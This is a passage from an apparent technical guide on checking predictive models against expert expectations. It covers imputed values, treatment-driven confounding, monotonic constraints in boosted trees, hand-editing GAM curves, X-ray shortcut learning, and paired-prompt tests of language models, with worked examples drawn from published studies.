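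Missing values caused a less obvious problem in Gennatas and colleagues' data. One input was the ratio of oxygen in a patient's blood to oxygen in the air they breathe, for which a high value is healthy. Staff often do not measure this ratio in healthier patients, and it was missing for 54% of patients in the data. The usual version of the dataset fills these gaps with the average, 332.6. Chang and colleagues found that two fitting methods produced a sharp drop in risk at 332, while the smooth method could not follow the drop and distorted the curve between 300 and 600.

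The filled-in values also distorted the comparison with the clinicians, who expected patients with ratios above about 337 to do well. The patient groups in this comparison left out everyone with a filled-in value, and most of the remaining patients were on breathing tubes. Among patients with high ratios, 13% of those with a tube died, compared with 4.6% of those without one, so the clinicians' expectation was sound for patients breathing on their own.

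A tall spike at a single value in the histogram is a good reason to suspect that missing values were filled in with a code or an average. The validator can exclude those cases, recompute the curve and see whether the mismatch remains.

### Decisions that shaped the data

In the following invented example, group A is at higher risk, so doctors usually send its members to intensive care.

| Group | Deaths without intensive care | Deaths with intensive care | Share receiving it | Observed deaths |
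|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 5% | 90% | 6.5% |
| B | 10% | 2.5% | 20% | 8.5% |

The observed rates are

A: 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%

B: 0.2 × 2.5% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.5%

Group A has twice the risk of death of group B under either kind of care, but has the lower death rate in the records. A model that isn't given the type of care as an input will correctly predict a risk of 6.5% for group A and 8.5% for group B. If the hospital then sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 7%, 200 of every 1,000 patients in group A will die instead of 65, assuming that care at home is no better than care without intensive treatment.

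Lengerich and colleagues, like many researchers, call this confounding. Strictly, a confounder affects both the input and the outcome, as age affects both blood pressure and the risk of death. Here, the care is a consequence of the input, because belonging to group A leads to intensive care. The distinction matters because the total effect of belonging to group A, including the better care, really is a lower death rate, but a doctor deciding whom to send home needs a different comparison.

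If the records include the type of care, the validator can compare death rates within each type and see the order of the two groups reverse. If not, hospital staff may know the policy, and data from a hospital with a different policy can test the explanation. At a hospital where only half of group A receives intensive care, the group's death rate should be 12.5%. It would rise above the other group's rate if fewer than about 77% of group A received intensive care.

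Some curves show signs of treatment decisions. Lengerich and colleagues search GAM curves for sudden jumps and for peaks, where risk rises and then falls. They ignore valleys, because for many measurements the healthy range is in the middle. In three versions of one hospital's intensive care records, the risk of death rose with blood sodium but fell above 150 units, and patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145. In the latest version, which has 76,540 hospital stays, they found that staff gave more water and electrolytes when sodium was above about 150. For creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble, the risk was highest between 3 and 5, and the use of continuous kidney support rose sharply at 3 and again at 6.

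These treatment records make the explanation much more convincing than the curves alone would, but they do not prove it. Lengerich and colleagues say that establishing the cause would require studies that follow new patients.

Earlier models can shape the data too. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model used to decide who may receive a scarce form of life support. If it predicts poor survival for stem-cell transplant patients, doctors will stop offering them life support, and their survival may fall. A model trained on the new records would then learn that these patients nearly always die.

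### Right for prediction, wrong for action

A teacher can use grades to estimate how many hours each student worked, but this relationship doesn't show what changing a grade would do. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that giving a student extra marks will not change the hours already worked.

A PD curve always describes what happens to the model's prediction when someone changes an input. Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables”*, separates this question about the machine from the question of what would happen in the world. The second question needs further assumptions. Zhao and Hastie show that the PD formula is identical to a standard formula for estimating causal effects, Judea Pearl's back-door adjustment:

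average outcome if x1 were set to v = average over r of E[outcome | x1 = v, r]

where r is the values of the other inputs. The PD curve can therefore estimate the causal effect of x1 if

- the model is close to the true relationship, including for the combinations of inputs that the average uses
- the other inputs account for every common cause of x1 and the outcome
- none of the other inputs is a consequence of x1.

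The data alone cannot establish the last two conditions. Zhao and Hastie tried this interpretation on house prices and air pollution in 506 areas around Boston, assuming that pollution did not cause any of the other inputs. Prices barely changed with pollution until it reached a high level, where they dropped. They say further investigation is needed to determine whether pollution or some unmeasured factor caused the drop.

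The third condition often fails, and experts may then reject a correct model. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, give an artificial example with parental income P, school funding F and a graduate's starting salary S:

F = 2P³ + noise

S = F − P² + noise

If P rises from 0 to 1 and funding stays fixed, salary falls by 1. If funding responds to P, funding rises by 2 and salary rises by 2 − 1 = 1. The PD curve of a perfect model shows the fall. An expert who expects children of richer parents to earn more is probably thinking of the rise, so the curve doesn't contradict the expert. Loftus and colleagues draw a curve for each case, using a separate causal model to work out how the other inputs would respond. If that causal model is wrong, the curve that includes those responses will be wrong too.

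Accurate predictions after launch do not show that acting on them was right. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer, then decides to reserve it for those with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have shorter predicted survival, so they lose the treatment, although they are the ones who benefit from it.

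Suppose the two types of tumour are equally common, and under the old policy 60% of patients with slow tumours and 40% of those with fast tumours survive six months. If survival with fast tumours falls to 20% without radiotherapy, the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because its predictions helped cause the deaths it predicted. *From algorithms to action* warns that many published cancer models could do harm in this way even though they predicted accurately in validation.

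A validator who needs to know how many people a change would harm cannot work that out from average risks, even if those averages are causally correct. In *Same Predictions, Different Harms*, Qi and Xiong (2026) construct two patient simulators in which half of the patients do badly under each of two treatments. The simulators make identical predictions for each treatment. In one simulator, nobody who does badly under the first treatment would have done well under the second, but in the other, a third of all patients do badly under the first and would have done well under the second.

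### When to change the expectation

Gennatas and colleagues found evidence against removing every relationship that experts reject and against keeping every one that predicts well. They removed the rules on which clinicians and the data disagreed most, then retrained the model. Its AUC fell on held-out patients from the original records, so a developer who trusted that score would have kept the rules. But the AUC rose on a later version of the database, both for the same patients with recoded measurements and for new patients from the next four years. The disputed rules had relied on features of the old records that did not carry over to the later version.

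When the researchers removed so many rules that only the 53 with the closest agreement remained, performance on the later data fell. Deferring completely to the clinicians would also have discarded what the data showed about urea and bilirubin. A surprising curve can be valuable even when treatment explains it. Lengerich and colleagues suggest that the fall in risk at high creatinine may mean that less severely ill patients would benefit from the same kidney treatment. Forcing the curve upwards would hide that possibility.

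This evidence favours investigating disagreements rather than settling them by a fixed rule, though it comes from one hospital's records and 15 clinicians. Sometimes the expectation needs refining. For patients over 80 whose other measurements were good, the clinicians estimated a higher risk than the data supported. Gennatas and colleagues conclude that the clinicians overestimated the danger of age itself, but Lengerich and colleagues found a rise in risk at 80 in all three versions of the same hospital's data. A better expectation might be that age raises risk on average, but less for people whose other measurements are good. Alternatively, these patients' risk may look low because doctors admit only the fitter over-80s to intensive care, which records of admitted patients alone can't rule out.

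The evidence needed to change an expectation depends on its original basis.

| Basis of the expectation | Evidence that would justify changing it |
|---|---|
| Physical or logical necessity | Proof that a condition of the rule does not hold in this case |
| Law or policy | A change in the law or policy, or a corrected legal reading |
| Strong evidence | A trial or several good studies of similar people and decisions, at least as reliable as the original evidence |
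| Professional judgement | No fault in the first six checks, and the same relationship in data from a place or period with different practices |

If a model will guide treatment, the new evidence also has to be about the treatment's effect, so more records made under the same treatment policy would not count.

A proposed explanation should lead to a new prediction that could fail. Suppose credit officers expected default risk to rise after 60, but the model predicts that it falls, and they now attribute the fall to steady pensions. Borrowers over 60 who still depend on wages should then show a smaller fall, or none. The officers should write down this prediction before anyone looks at those borrowers, and the validator should test it on cases that weren't used to form the explanation. If the prediction fails, the mismatch stays unexplained. If it succeeds and the other evidence is good enough,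 the officers can add a new expectation to the record.

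## Correcting a relationship and checking the model again

The right remedy for a mismatch depends on its cause. Many developers would respond to the asthma problem by deleting the asthma input and retraining, but the retrained model can then make the same error for patients who do not have asthma.

| Remedy | When it fits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the data | The records are wrong, for example because of a leaked outcome | New cases arrive with the same fault |
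| Add a missing input | A factor such as the type of care explains the mismatch | Nobody knows its value when the model makes its prediction |
| Remove an input | The input leaks the outcome, or the law forbids its use | Correlated inputs take over its effect |
| Merge inputs | Several inputs record nearly the same thing | The merged input hides a real difference |
| Constrain the training | The direction is certain for every case | A wrong direction applies everywhere |
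| Edit a curve by hand | The model is additive and the cause is understood | The edit hides a fault in the data |
| Use a simpler model | Reviewers cannot find all the faults in a complex one | The simpler model has learned the same fault |
| Restrict the model's use | The data cannot supply the right answer for some cases | Staff ignore the restriction |

Some mismatches do not require a change to the model. The model that subtracts the weight of a patient's clothes is right to do so, and the developers should correct their expectation instead.

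### Repairing data and adding inputs

When the records are at fault, developers repair the data first, because every other remedy leaves the bad records for the next model to learn from. In the pneumonia data, Caruana and colleagues found a heart rate of 0 recorded for 91% of the patients and no rates between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently entered 0 for any rate they considered normal. The developers can turn the zeros into a separate category, "normal or not measured", but they can't recover the real values.

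Some apparent repairs make the data worse. Caruana and colleagues mention the option of recording every asthma patient as having died, to reflect their intensive care. A model trained on those records would no longer predict low risk for asthma patients, but it would not distinguish receiving intensive care from dying.

Adding an input can correct a relationship if the records contain the missing factor. In the previous section's invented example, group A had twice group B's risk of death under either kind of care but a lower death rate overall. A model that receives the type of care as an input can learn that group A's risk is higher, and the hospital can then use the model to predict each patient's risk without intensive care. The prediction for group A would be based on the 10% of its members who did not receive intensive care. If doctors withheld it because those patients were less ill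 in ways that nobody recorded, the prediction would still be too low.

### Where the effect of a removed input goes

Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of death, minus 4 percentage points for asthma and plus 2 points for wheezing. Among patients who wheeze, 60% have asthma, compared with 10% of the others. If the developers remove asthma and retrain, the best the model can do is to predict the average for each remaining group:

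wheezing: 10 + 2 − 0.6 × 4 = 9.6%

no wheezing: 10 − 0.1 × 4 = 9.6%

Wheezing now seems to have no effect, because its estimated effect includes the misleading benefit of asthma. The prediction for patients who wheeze but don't have asthma has fallen from 12% to 9.6%, so the correction has made the model more dangerous for them. The correction has also removed the asthma curve, which was the clearest sign of the problem.

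Caruana therefore advises developers to keep a suspect input during training, so that the model attributes as much as possible to it, and to delete or edit its term afterwards. In the example, deleting the asthma term after training leaves wheezing at plus 2 points. This method works only for models with separate terms, such as generalized additive models (GAMs). A lender would also need legal advice before training a model with an input that the law forbids it to use.

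Merging inputs is useful when they duplicate each other, as when one type of employer is recorded under three names. It also helps when two inputs are nearly identical and training splits their shared effect between them arbitrarily, because experts can then judge a single curve for the merged input.

### How a monotonic constraint works inside a boosted tree

When experts are sure of a direction, developers can force the model to follow it. XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints*, a page of documentation for a popular library for boosted trees, defines an increasing constraint as

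f(x, r) ≤ f(x′, r) whenever x ≤ x′

where r is any setting of the other inputs. This is much stronger than requiring the partial dependence (PD) curve to rise, because it applies to every individual case.

Each small tree in a boosted model repeatedly splits the cases in two, for example into applicants with fewer than two missed payments and applicants with two or more, and gives each final group a score. To keep a tree monotonic, the program has to do two things:

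1. When it considers a split on the constrained input, it compares the scores of the two sides. If they are in the wrong order, it rejects the split or gives both sides the same score.
2. It puts limits on all later splits within each side, because otherwise a later split could reverse the order.

If every tree is monotonic in an input, so is their sum.

The limits can be stricter than necessary. *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020) gives an example, restated here in terms of loans. A tree splits applicants by missed payments and scores those with few at 0.3 and those with many at 0.6. At the time, LightGBM, another library, used the midpoint, 0.45, as a ceiling for every later group on the low side and a floor for every later group on the high side. Suppose the tree next splits the applicants with many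 missed payments by loan size, and scores small loans at 0.5 and large loans at 0.8. If the correct score for large loans with few missed payments is 0.7, it would satisfy the constraint because it is less than 0.8, but the ceiling forces it down to 0.45.

Auguste and colleagues replaced the midpoint with limits based on the actual scores of the groups on the other side. Their fast version raises the ceiling to 0.5, the lowest score on the high side. A slower version tracks which groups need comparing and raises the ceiling to 0.7. They also made the program less likely to split on a constrained input near the top of a tree, where the limits affect the most groups. On US census data, the best combination lowered the training criterion's error by up to 1% early in training, but by about 0.1% at its best point.

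Constraints can also leave a model too simple. XGBoost's faster methods evaluate only a limited number of candidate splits, and a constraint may rule out all of them, so the tree stops growing early. The documentation suggests allowing more candidate splits.

### What constraints cost, and how a model gets round them

Koklev measured how much constraints reduce predictive performance by training boosted trees with and without them on five credit datasets, using three libraries. The table gives averages across the libraries. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. Both changes are relative to the unconstrained model.

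| Dataset | Training cases | Constrained inputs | Fall in AUC | Rise in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German loans | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The constraints barely reduced performance on the two largest datasets. The loss was greatest for the Polish companies, where Koklev had constrained many inputs relative to the number of cases. The AUC alone would have been misleading there, because it measures only how well the model ranks cases. A bank that sets interest rates from the predicted probabilities would care more about the 12.9%.

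The Polish result also raises doubts about the expectations themselves. Reversing all the constraints lowered AUC only 1.6 times as much as imposing them as intended on the Polish data, but about 100 times as much on Give Me Some Credit. Koklev suggests rethinking the constraints when they lower AUC nearly as much as reversed ones do. A validator could ask the developers to remove them a few at a time to see which ones lower AUC.

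Correlated inputs cause a different problem, which the developers of InterpretML, a free library for fitting GAMs, discuss with users in InterpretML's *Monotone models*. Suppose the data contain two copies of an input, and only the first has an increasing constraint. Training could return the score

1·x1 − 3·x2

The curve for x1 rises, as required. But the two inputs always move together, so raising both by 1 lowers the score by 2. Caruana, who took part in the discussion, says that this can happen with any learning method and that inputs in complex datasets are almost always correlated. The validator can detect the problem by changing the correlated inputs together.

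The alternative is to train the GAM without constraints and make the curve monotonic afterwards with isotonic regression, the method that Inouye and colleagues used to score violations. The library gives more weight to values with more cases. If a curve should rise but has heights of 1, 3 and 2, based on 100, 100 and 300 cases, the last two heights both become (100 × 3 + 300 × 2)/400 = 2.25.

Some users objected that editing a curve after training changes the model's output but not what it learned, while training with the constraint lets the other curves adapt. Caruana agreed that constraints during training are best for a lender that needs predictions to be monotonic in every input. Otherwise, the developers recommend editing after training unless the relationship is certain, as it may be in a physical system. According to InterpretML's reference page for *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*,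 straightening a curve does not affect terms for pairs of inputs. If predictions must be monotonic in age, the model should have no pair terms that involve age.

### The prostate cancer study

*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) best shows the whole process, from asking experts to retraining. The researchers, mostly at Stanford University, selected 85,432 men from a national American database of cancer patients. The men had been diagnosed with prostate cancer in 2004 or 2005, and their first treatment was radiation or surgery to remove the prostate. Ten years after treatment, 74.9% were alive. The model predicted whether each man would be, using 23 inputs about his personal background, the state of his cancer, and his treatment.

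Five clinicians answered a survey that asked how an increase in each input would affect survival if the others stayed fixed. The researchers looked for inputs on which a majority agreed that the effect always went in one direction, then discussed these with their main clinical collaborator. This produced nine expectations, all of them that survival should never rise as the input increases:

- age at diagnosis
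- a score for other illnesses
- four measures of the cancer's stage: the original tumour, the lymph nodes, distant spread and an overall stage group
- the level of PSA, a protein in the blood that prostate cancer can raise
- two Gleason patterns, which grade how abnormal the cancer cells look

The researchers trained boosted trees on 68,345 of the patients and kept 17,087 for testing. The PD curves for tumour stage, PSA and the secondary Gleason pattern contradicted the expectations, with predicted survival going up and down as the disease became worse. This happened even at values with plenty of patients, so a shortage of data could not fully explain it. The researchers then retrained the model with the nine constraints, and the curves became monotonic. Both models had an AUC of 0.77.

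To find out whether the amount of data mattered, they repeated the comparison with 18 training sizes from 100 to 8,000 patients, drawing 300 random training sets of each size. The constrained models predicted better with 100 or 200 patients, and the two kinds performed about equally well from 300 patients upwards. As the training sets grew, the average gap between their predictions and the share of patient pairs they ranked differently both shrank, but levelled off above zero. This is another example of underspecification, and here the developers could impose the clinicians' view without measurably worsening the predictions.

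When the researchers reversed the constraints, so that older age and later stages could never lower predicted survival, performance was significantly worse at every training size. The data therefore support the general direction of the nine relationships taken together, but do not settle whether the smaller rises and falls are real.

This test would not protect a correct expectation that the data contradict, such as the one about asthma in the pneumonia study.

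The study is also limited to one disease and one database. The researchers excluded men last seen alive before ten years had passed, because their ten-year outcomes were unknown, and the remaining patients seem to have been healthier than those in the full database. The researchers also judged violations from PD curves, which can hide opposite effects in different patients.

### Could clinicians tell the two models apart?

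The researchers also wanted to know whether clinicians could improve a model by giving feedback on individual predictions, much as people rate a chatbot's answers. This requires clinicians to recognise the better model from its explanations. Six clinicians each judged 36 patients, for a total of 216. For each patient, they saw two bar charts side by side in random order, one from a constrained model and one from an unconstrained model. Each chart showed the five inputs with the largest Shapley attributions in that model. The clinicians chose the prediction they thought was better and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They had watched a ten-minute video and answered ten questions about the task, but nobody had told them how the models differed.

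Each model was trained on 400 patients, a size at which the two kinds predicted about equally well. The researchers chose nine pairs of models from the quarter of pairs with the largest differences in attributions. They chose half of the patients from those on whom the two models in a pair differed most.

They then tested whether the constrained model was a more popular choice when the two explanations differed more. For each patient, the SHAP distance adds up the absolute differences between the two models' attributions. A logistic regression that allowed for differences between the nine pairs gave a coefficient of 0.2947 per unit of distance, with a standard error of 0.137 and p = 0.031. As an odds ratio, this is

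exp(0.2947) ≈ 1.34

so each extra unit of distance multiplied the odds of choosing the constrained model by 1.34, with a 95% interval of about 1.03 to 1.76. If a clinician had an even chance of choosing it at one distance, the chance would be about 57% at a distance one unit greater.

The researchers take this as first evidence that clinicians can give useful feedback of this kind, but that conclusion looks optimistic given the results in the study's appendix. Overall, the clinicians chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% interval 41.2% to 54.2%), which is no better than chance. Their average confidence was nearly the same whether they chose the constrained model (2.62) or the other one (2.65), so confidence did not help to identify the better choices. If they favoured the constrained model more at large distances but chose it less than half the time overall, they must have tended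 to choose the unconstrained model at small distances.

Because each patient went to only one clinician, the study can't show whether clinicians would agree. The regression also did not allow for differences between the six clinicians, so the p-value may understate the uncertainty. And five bars for one patient may not show that a curve reverses direction somewhere else. Validators have much better evidence for asking experts directly about each input, as the survey did, than for asking them to choose between explanations.

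### Editing curves by hand

A GAM allows a more precise correction because developers can change part of one curve without altering the rest. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) introduced a program that lets doctors and data scientists do this on screen. The paper also illustrates why developers might choose a simpler model. On the pneumonia data, a GAM had an AUC of 0.853, compared with 0.850 for boosted trees and 0.845 for a random forest. All three had learned that the risk of death falls sharply after the age of 100, but only the GAM showed this in an editable curve.

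Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, describe the edits that their team made with a physician, using a sample of 5,000 patients to monitor the effects:

- **Over 100.** The model gave these patients about the same risk as people 30 years younger. The team raised the curve to the level of patients slightly under 100. The edit affected 28 patients and changed two correct predictions of survival into wrong predictions of death, which lowered accuracy by 2/5,000, or 0.0004.
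- **From 81 to 87.** The predicted probability of death jumped by 4.89% between the ages of 86 and 87. The team replaced this part of the curve with a straight line, so that patients just under 87 would not miss out on care.
- **Asthma.** The team changed the score for asthma from −0.2 to 0. This multiplies the odds of death by exp(0.2), or about 1.22, so a patient with a predicted risk of 10% moves to about 12%.

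They call the asthma edit conservative because asthma patients may have a higher risk than average. The data can't show how much higher, so any positive score would have been a guess. The tiny loss of accuracy does not show that the edits were right, because it was measured on a sample of the training data, where outcomes reflect the hospital care that caused the asthma problem.

The choice of correction method also matters. In a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, the curve for breathing rate had small dips where it should have risen. Replacing the curve with a straight line would have removed the dips, but also a flat stretch that the physician considered real. Mild lung conditions often raise a child's breathing rate without any need for sepsis treatment. The team used isotonic regression, which removed the dips and kept the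 flat stretch.

The main objection to hand editing is that a smooth curve can hide a fault in the records. In the intensive care data, filled-in averages caused a sharp drop in risk that an editor could smooth out in seconds. The curve would then look sensible, but the filled-in values would still be in the data, and the next version of the model would learn the drop again. The drop in risk after age 100 could also come from a few unusual records, and the team says that finding the true effect of age would take further study.

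People who edit a model can also be wrong. The clinicians who underestimated the danger of high urea and bilirubin could have flattened two correct curves. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to edit a loan model in which the predicted chance of repayment rose as debt went from 0% to 3% of income. Five thought this made sense, since people without debts may have little experience of repaying loans. Two of those five removed the pattern anyway, one to make the curve monotonic and the other to avoid penalising people with no debt. Another kept it, and another wanted to ask finance experts first. One participant worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

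The program records every edit with the time and a message, can undo it, and shows which groups of patients it affects. The over-100 edit, for example, mostly affected women. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these features don't prevent a careless or malicious edit. An organisation can reduce the risk by allowing an edit only after someone has established the cause of the mismatch and a second person has approved the edit.

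A team can also agree on its rules before it sees any curves. Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) did this in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission*, for a model that predicts which patients will return to intensive care within three days of leaving it. They used 15,589 stays at a German hospital. Two senior physicians and the model's developer first agreed on reasons for excluding a curve, then reviewed the curves together and removed those with serious problems. The final model used 67 inputs and had an AUC of 0.680, compared with 0.681 for an earlier version with 80 curves. The researchers also tested the approach on an American hospital's data, where the AUC was 0.760, but they retrained the model on those records first. The result therefore supports the choice of inputs but does not show whether the new curves were safe.

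### What to rerun

Every correction creates a new model, and the earlier results may not apply to it.

| Correction | What can change | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Anything that involves retraining | Every relationship in the model | The whole check, including expectations that the old model met |
| A hand edit to one curve | Predictions for cases in the edited range | All tests involving that input, the plausible range, accuracy, calibration, and a count of changed decisions |
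| Restricted use | The population that the model serves | Failure rates, sensitivity indices and accuracy for the remaining cases |

Calibration means predicted risks match actual rates, so that about 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% die. An edit that raises one group's predicted risk also raises the average prediction. Developers should not automatically adjust the model to bring the average back down, because this would lower everyone else's predicted risk.

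A model constrained so that more missed payments never lower the predicted risk will always pass a test of that relationship, so passing no longer shows that anyone has fixed the underlying problem. Other expectations still need testing. Kumar's earthquake model obeyed its monotonic constraint but broke three expectations of other kinds. The guarantee may also depend on how people use the model. For example, the choice model adapter could respond wrongly to a price when users reran the whole system.

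Removing a misleading pattern can lower the held-out score, so before making the correction, the team should write down how large a fall it expects and for which cases. For the asthma edit, predictions should become less accurate for asthma patients and stay the same for everyone else. If accuracy falls for other patients, something else has changed. Data from a place or period with different practices provide a better test, as they did for the disputed rules that Gennatas and colleagues removed.

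### Avoiding a model that merely learns to pass

Repeated testing gives a bad model repeated chances. Suppose a lender allows a directional test to fail for at most 2% of applicants, and the validator tests 100 of them. A model that really fails for 4% has about a 23% chance of passing by luck. If the developers make five changes that do no good, and the validator tests each version on 100 new applicants, the chance that at least one version passes is

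1 − 0.77⁵ ≈ 73%

Testing 1,000 applicants each time would reduce the chance of a lucky pass to less than one in 1,000 per attempt. Reusing the same 100 applicants is worse than drawing new ones, because the developers can adjust the model until those particular cases pass.

The validator should therefore keep two sets of cases. The developers can use the first as often as they like to find faults and try out corrections. The validator keeps the second from the developers, uses it only when they say the model is finished, and reports only whether the model met each expectation. If the model fails and the developers learn which cases were responsible, the validator moves those cases to the first set and draws new ones. The same applies to a solver's counterexamples. Adding each one to the training data may remove that violation but leave a similar one nearby, so the solver has to search the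 new model from the start.

The tolerances should stay as the experts wrote them. If one turns out to be unreasonable, the experts can change it for a reason that would apply to any model, with the date and the old value on record. The record should also list every version the team tested, including the failures, because passing on the first attempt is stronger evidence for a model than passing on the ninth.

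It helps to decide, before the first correction, how many to attempt. If the developers reach that limit without fixing the relationship, they probably haven't found the real cause, and the lender can choose a simpler model or have staff decide the affected applications.

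## Models that take images, signals or text

An expert can say how a prediction should respond to income or age because each means something on its own, unlike a single pixel or one sample of an electrical signal. For example, a model that receives 1.5 seconds of a heartbeat, measured 125 times a second, has about 187 inputs, and a cardiologist has no expectation about how the prediction should respond to the 94th. A validator could compute a partial dependence (PD) curve for that input, but it would show predictions for unrealistic heartbeats that jump at a single instant.

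Expectations for these models have to concern edits that mean something to a person.

| Input | Edit | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat | Make the whole trace slightly taller | The class stays the same |
| Chest X-ray | Cover the marker that shows which hospital took the image | The predicted risk stays the same |
| Restaurant review | Add "The food was cold" | The predicted rating never rises |
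| Patient's message to a clinic | Add that the chest pain has spread to the left arm | The urgency never falls |

Testing then works as it does for named inputs, except that the validator also has to check that the edit changed nothing else. Covering a marker leaves a blank patch, and the patch itself may change the prediction. To check for this, the validator can cover an equally large area elsewhere on the same X-ray and compare the predictions.

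### Editing a heartbeat

*Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) describes an editor that lets clinicians make such changes themselves. The underlying model classifies single heartbeats as normal or as one of three irregular types. It classified 98.3% of 20,284 test beats correctly, although about 89% of them were normal, and it recognised only about 70% of the beats of two irregular types.

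A cardiologist helped the researchers choose four edits: stretch, compress, amplify and dampen. A clinician applies one to the whole beat or to a selected part and runs the model again. The screen then shows the 50 training beats the model treats as most similar, with their classes. Supraventricular ectopic beats, which start outside the heart's normal pacemaker but above the lower chambers, tend to be narrow. A clinician might therefore predict that stretching one will move the result towards "normal", and in the paper's example it did.

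Eleven physicians and three medical students tried the editor, and ten of the 14 used it to test predictions about how the model would respond to a change. One participant thought the model had labelled a beat "ventricular ectopic" (an extra beat from the lower chambers) because it was narrow, and predicted that stretching it would change the label to normal. The label did change, and the participant became more confident in the model. But ventricular beats are typically broad, as another participant said about a different case, so the test had confirmed a mistaken expectation.

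The model may have passed this test by accident. Several participants made edits they expected to produce an irregular beat, but the result moved towards "normal" instead, because the model had seen few irregular beats in training. If many edits lead to "normal", a test that expects "normal" is easy to pass. The validator should also choose edits that ought to produce an irregular beat, and should write down the medical reason for each prediction before running the test.

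The study offers little evidence that the editor improved decisions. When the model was wrong, participants agreed with it 73% of the time if they saw highlighted parts of the signal, 48% if they saw similar beats, and 50% if they had both similar beats and the editor.

### A shortcut in chest X-rays

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the outcome in the available data for a reason unrelated to the task. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues documented one in a study of 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2% of the images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), so an image's source helped predict the diagnosis. A network trained on images from both had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana University.

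The researchers' network could identify the source of an NIH image 99.95% of the time. Ranking the combined images only by hospital system, without looking at any lungs, predicted pneumonia with an AUC of 0.861. When the researchers resampled the training images so that both sources had the same rate of pneumonia, the advantage of knowing the source disappeared. When they made the rate ten times higher at one source, performance improved on images from those two sources but not on images from Indiana.

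A validator can look for this kind of shortcut without editing any image by computing the AUC separately for each hospital, because knowing the hospital cannot help to rank patients within it. But the networks could also recognise which department had taken an image, and very ill patients are concentrated in some departments, so the same problem can occur within a single hospital.

### Tests for text

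Text is easier to edit than images. In 2020 Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published CheckList, a method that brought systematic tests of this kind to language software. It has three types of test: minimum functionality tests, which use simple sentences whose correct answer is obvious; invariance tests, which make an edit that should not change the answer; and directional tests.

Researchers used CheckList to test commercial programs that judge whether a text is positive or negative. Replacing one place name with another in tweets about airlines changed the answer of Google's program in 20.8% of tests. Adding a plainly negative phrase made its answer noticeably more positive in 34.6% of tests. In a separate experiment, practitioners who used CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as those who didn't, and found almost three times as many faults.

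Those failure rates are for software from 2020 and are now only of historical interest, but the three types of test work on any model that reads text. To estimate how often a model will fail in use, the validator has to edit real messages.

### Paired prompts

The usual directional test for a large language model compares its replies to two prompts that differ in one fact.

Suppose a clinic wants a language model to sort patients' messages into urgent and routine. A patient's type of insurance should not affect the answer. A validator takes 200 real messages, prepares two versions of each, one mentioning private insurance and the other public, and finds that the model's answers differ in 14 of the 200 pairs. The failure rate is 7%, and Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval of about 4% to 11%. If the clinic decided beforehand to accept at most 2%, the model fails the test.

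Insurance may not be the cause, though. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The validator should therefore also run each unchanged message twice. If 9 of the 200 messages (4.5%) change class between runs, the difference from 7% is too small to show that insurance matters.

The direction of the changes can settle the question. Random variation is equally likely to favour either version. Suppose that in 13 of the 14 changed pairs, the patient with public insurance gets the less urgent label. The probability of a split at least that uneven from random variation alone is

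2 × (14 + 1) / 2¹⁴ ≈ 0.2%

so the validator can be fairly sure that the model treats the two groups differently.

Paired prompts can also reveal the cause of an error. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system in which one language model looks for odd behaviour in another, then tests possible causes with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. In one case, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, had to explain a short program containing a function that returns random numbers. It misstated the range of those numbers in 26 of 30 answers. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", which did not match how the code used them. When the system renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers. A full investigation costs about $1 to $2.

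Changing one word can change several facts at once. A first name suggests sex, age and ethnic background, so a validator who swaps "Emily" for "Mohammed" cannot tell which of these traits the model responded to. Testing many names from each group, or stating the trait directly, reduces this problem.

### Matching averages without matching responses

Some researchers use language models in place of people in surveys and experiments, and check the models by comparing their average answers with human averages. Nakajima (2026), in *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap*, tested how reliable this check is. GPT-4.1 was given sixteen short persona descriptions, such as patient and agreeable or impulsive and competitive, and played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting in any single round but both do better if both cooperate.

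Before collecting the data, Nakajima wrote down that average cooperation in the first round should be between 0.36 and 0.63. The panel of personas fell within this range in three of four conditions and missed it by 0.011 in the fourth.

The conditions combined two wordings with two chances of another round, 10% and 90%. Players have more to gain from cooperating when the game is likely to continue, so a useful substitute for people has to respond correctly to that chance. Average cooperation rose by 0.083 with one wording and 0.078 with the other, but the 95% intervals ran from about −0.17 to 0.33 and from −0.18 to 0.33, so the data are compatible with a fall, no change or a large rise. The criterion could not have settled this, because it allowed both averages to be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.63, and the change between them could therefore be anything from −0.27 to 0.27.

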